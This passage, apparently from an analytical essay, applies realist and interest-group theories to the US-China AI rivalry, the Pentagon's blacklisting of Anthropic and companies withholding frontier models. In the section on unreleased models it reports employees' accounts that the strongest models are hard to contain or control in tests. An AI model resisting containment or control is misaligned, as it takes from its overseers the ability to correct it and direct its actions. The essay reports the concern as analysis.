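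One common myth is that one loss leads to others. In 1898 Britain and France came close to war over Fashoda, an outpost on the Upper Nile. British leaders feared that a handful of French explorers might dam the river and ruin Egypt, which would cost Britain the Suez Canal, then India, and finally its economy. Another myth is that the enemy is deadly but too timid to respond. The Japanese officer Ishiwara Kanji thought war with the United States was inevitable, yet he counted on the Americans to stand by while Japan seized the resources it needed for that war.

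The argument that a Chinese lead in AI would end in permanent Chinese domination also depends on many steps, and Fearon doubts one of the most important, that AI could disarm a nuclear power. Nobody can rule out that sequence, because superintelligence has no precedent. But an American who believes the argument and still expects China to accept chip controls without retaliating is making the same mistake as Ishiwara.

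### Who promoted the race with China

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* collects evidence that American AI companies have promoted a threat in this way. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report it cites, OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website claiming that a Californian bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than thirty times in its comments on Trump's AI Action Plan, and used the rivalry to argue for policies including faster data-centre construction and looser copyright rules.

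Military suppliers did the same. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, warned a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times more on AI than the United States. His company won a $249 million Pentagon deal in the same period. In January 2025 he bought a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell Trump that America must win "the AI War".

This is good evidence that companies used the story and had something to gain from it, but weaker evidence that the story changed policy. The Pentagon's annual request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, but Russia invaded Ukraine and OpenAI released ChatGPT in those years too. Nor was profit the only motive. Transformer traces the Biden administration's fear of losing a race to human-level AI partly to think tanks funded by Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes. (The foundation,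 since renamed Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.)

The companies also disagreed about chip export controls. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for tighter controls and warned that China could overtake the United States economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first. Nvidia called the controls "misguided" and argued that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Members of a logrolling coalition can all get their programmes, but Anthropic and Nvidia could not both get their way on chips. Both could appeal to the race with China, so that argument alone did not determine the policy.

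Realists can reply that the two countries would be rivals anyway. In 2014 China set out to lead the world in chips, and in 2017 it set out to do the same in AI. American lobbyists did not write those plans. The US government also imposed the 2022 export controls even though they cost Nvidia a great deal of business. But this reply explains the rivalry in general better than it explains the idea of a race to superintelligence. China's AI Plus plan does not mention AGI, and Transformer notes that the Chinese government has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power, as a serious state programme to build AGI would require.

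American companies probably did more to shape how Americans see the rivalry with China than to cause it. But the way Americans describe the rivalry can still make it worse, because people in China pay attention to it. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, a Chinese participant said that the US AI Action Plan's opening line about a race for global dominance made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules.

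### Technological momentum

The competition might also continue without much help from either an enemy or a lobby, simply because the technology keeps improving. Shkurti Özdemir (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence ‘Arms Dynamics’*, tested this idea using three models from the scholar Barry Buzan, which researchers had mostly applied to the United States and the Soviet Union:

- **Action and reaction.** States arm in response to threats from each other.
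- **Domestic structure.** Laboratories, arms makers and armed forces at home keep the buildup going.
- **Technological imperative.** Civilian and military technology advance together, and a state that stands still ends up with obsolete weapons.

Shkurti Özdemir found that outside threats and domestic motives both contributed to the rivalry, but judged the technological imperative to be the main force. Shkurti Özdemir called the rivalry an "arms competition" instead of an arms race because neither country seemed willing to start a war in the short term.

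Later events support part of this. The two countries have not fought, and states with little chance of leading in AI, such as India, have also invested in it, which fear of a rival does not explain very well. But the technology improved throughout 2025 and 2026 while American chip policy went back and forth, and steady pressure in one direction can't explain those reversals. The export bans and rare-earth restrictions of those years look much more like each country responding to the other.

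Technological momentum also depends partly on the other two forces. AI improves quickly because companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on it, and some justify the spending by pointing to China. Buzan saw technology as the setting in which the other two operate, much as anarchy is the setting for international politics. If he was right, ranking technology against them makes little sense.

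### How institutions filter outside pressure

Neoclassical realists agree with structural realists that the international system puts pressure on every great power, but they argue that a state's leaders and institutions affect how it responds. The political scientist Gideon Rose named the approach in 1998.

*Algorithmic Bipolarity* (Şahin, 2026) compares military AI in the United States and China. Both armed forces want to combine data from many sensors, pass targets to weapons quickly and make decisions faster than the enemy. Şahin attributes these shared aims to outside pressure, and the differences in how the two countries organise the work to four domestic filters: the type of regime, the ties between state and industry, strategic culture and leaders' perceptions, and the rules on data.

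In the United States, the Pentagon relies on private companies that can object to projects or withdraw from them. After its employees protested, Google decided in 2018 not to renew its contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. In China, the party-state directs companies such as Huawei and Alibaba more closely, and military-civil fusion makes it easier to pass their technology to the army. Şahin thinks this helps China move faster and on a larger scale. The American armed forces have a different advantage, because they can test their systems in real wars while China relies more on simulations.

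The comparison cannot show which filter matters most, because the two countries differ in all four. Şahin also relies heavily on official strategies, which show what governments intend better than what they achieve. Outside pressure is hard to separate from its effects, since Şahin defines it partly as the intensity of competition in algorithms. Neoclassical realism can also explain any outcome after the fact, by attributing a state's response to pressure to the system and a lack of response to a filter.

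Şahin's point about companies is easier to test. The journal received the paper in January 2026, a month before the American government punished a company for refusing its terms.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Structural realists usually count a country's capabilities as if its government could use all of them. Waltz knew that large companies mattered, but he thought states would rewrite the rules governing them in a crisis. Fareed Zakaria, by contrast, argued in *From Wealth to Power* (1998) that the United States expanded little in the decades after its Civil War because its federal government was too weak to use the country's growing wealth. The US government may similarly have less power than an American lead in AI suggests if private companies build the models and can refuse to supply them.

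American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, under terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It did not think Claude was reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and it thought the law had not caught up with the surveillance that AI made possible.

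On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The US District Court for the Northern District of California observed in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the second threat would have made Anthropic essential to national security rather than a danger to it. Anthropic refused. Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth carried out his first threat.

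He used two different laws, so the dispute went to two courts, which disagreed. In August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model of its kind. Anthropic could not enforce its terms by technical means or directly see how the Pentagon used Claude.

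In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the majority accepted Hegseth's concern that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling leaves companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The case was still open in mid-November (Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

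The dispute partly supports Waltz. The state did change the rules, and Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. But the government did not get the unrestricted access it had demanded, and it cut off a leading developer over terms the developer could not technically enforce. Offensive realists would expect a state to try harder to keep such a supplier. Hegseth answered that he had many others, and that none of them would ever have a veto over the Pentagon. A realist could accept that reasoning, since control over the use of force is close to the core of what a state is. Yet Hegseth had also praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and by August the government was discussing work with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, in sensitive areas.

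Domestic politics explains some of what realism does not. Trump denounced Anthropic as radical left and "woke", which has more to do with American party politics than with China. Şahin was right that an American company can refuse the military, and it is hard to imagine a Chinese developer suing the army over a contract. But refusing can be very expensive, so other companies may be more hesitant to do so.

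### Models that companies keep to themselves

Companies can also limit what the public and other states know about American AI. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest models can be safely released. More than two dozen people told her about the internal debates. They described unreleased models that are far more powerful than the public ones and hard to contain or control in tests. Some employees want to reserve future models for internal use, and others want to stop training new ones.

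OpenAI told Mills it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, but that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Neither company said it would permanently withhold its strongest models.

Withholding models makes the American lead harder to measure. Suppose Chinese companies release models that match American ones three months after the American release. If American companies first keep each model private for five months and Chinese companies for only one, the real gap is seven months. If the delays are reversed, China is a month ahead. A government that cannot see the real gap may assume the worst, which could intensify the security dilemma.

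A withheld model can still add to American power if the company keeps using it. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Withholding a model may also extend the American lead, because Chinese developers cannot train on the outputs of a model they cannot access. An offensive realist might welcome that, but the people Mills interviewed were worried about losing control of the models and about executives putting profit before safety. Competition with China was not among their reasons.

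### Three decisions compared

The table sets out what each theory would lead one to expect in three decisions.

| Decision | Structural realism | Interest groups | Neoclassical realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China | Offensive realists expect a refusal, because China gains computing power | Approval, because Nvidia gains a lot and the risk falls on everyone | Depends on what leaders believe about AI and who advises them |
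| Whether to speed up permits for data centres | Approval, because computing power adds to national strength | Approval, along with other favours for AI companies | Approval, with private companies doing the building |
| Whether to release a powerful new model | The government decides, according to the effect on rivals | The company releases it if that pays | The company decides, within limits that the state sets |

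Interest groups explain the chip sales better than structural realism does, but they don't explain the timing. Nvidia also opposed strict controls under Biden, and lost. China was a rival under both presidents, but the officials had changed. Key Biden officials feared that whoever reached AGI first would gain a lasting advantage, whereas Trump's adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". His colleague David Sacks thought it better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to build its own. People with these views had less reason to refuse Nvidia. Their beliefs and Nvidia's lobbying together explain more of the decision than the balance of power does, though the two influences are hard to separate because both men came to government from technology investing.

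Outside pressure explains more of the data-centre policy than lobbying does, because China also promotes data centres and Silicon Valley companies do not lobby its government. The two governments use different methods, as neoclassical realists would expect. The Chinese state organises and subsidises construction, while Washington removes obstacles for private builders. Neoclassical realism therefore explains this decision best, although both governments may simply want economic growth. Lobbying better explains requests that have less to do with national strength, such as OpenAI's on copyright. It also explains some of the rhetoric. The head of the American Edge Project, a group funded by Meta, claimed that Chinese propaganda was trying to persuade Americans to stop building data centres.

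None of the three theories explains well why a company would keep a powerful model internal. If Mills's sources are right, the main reason is that the developers doubt they can control it. A company that wanted only revenue would be tempted to release a model far better than its competitors', though it might hesitate because it feared lawsuits or didn't want competitors to copy the model. Realism would explain more if the government made these decisions with rivals in mind. The government may have begun to do so, if VandeHei is right that it has blocked some unreleased models.
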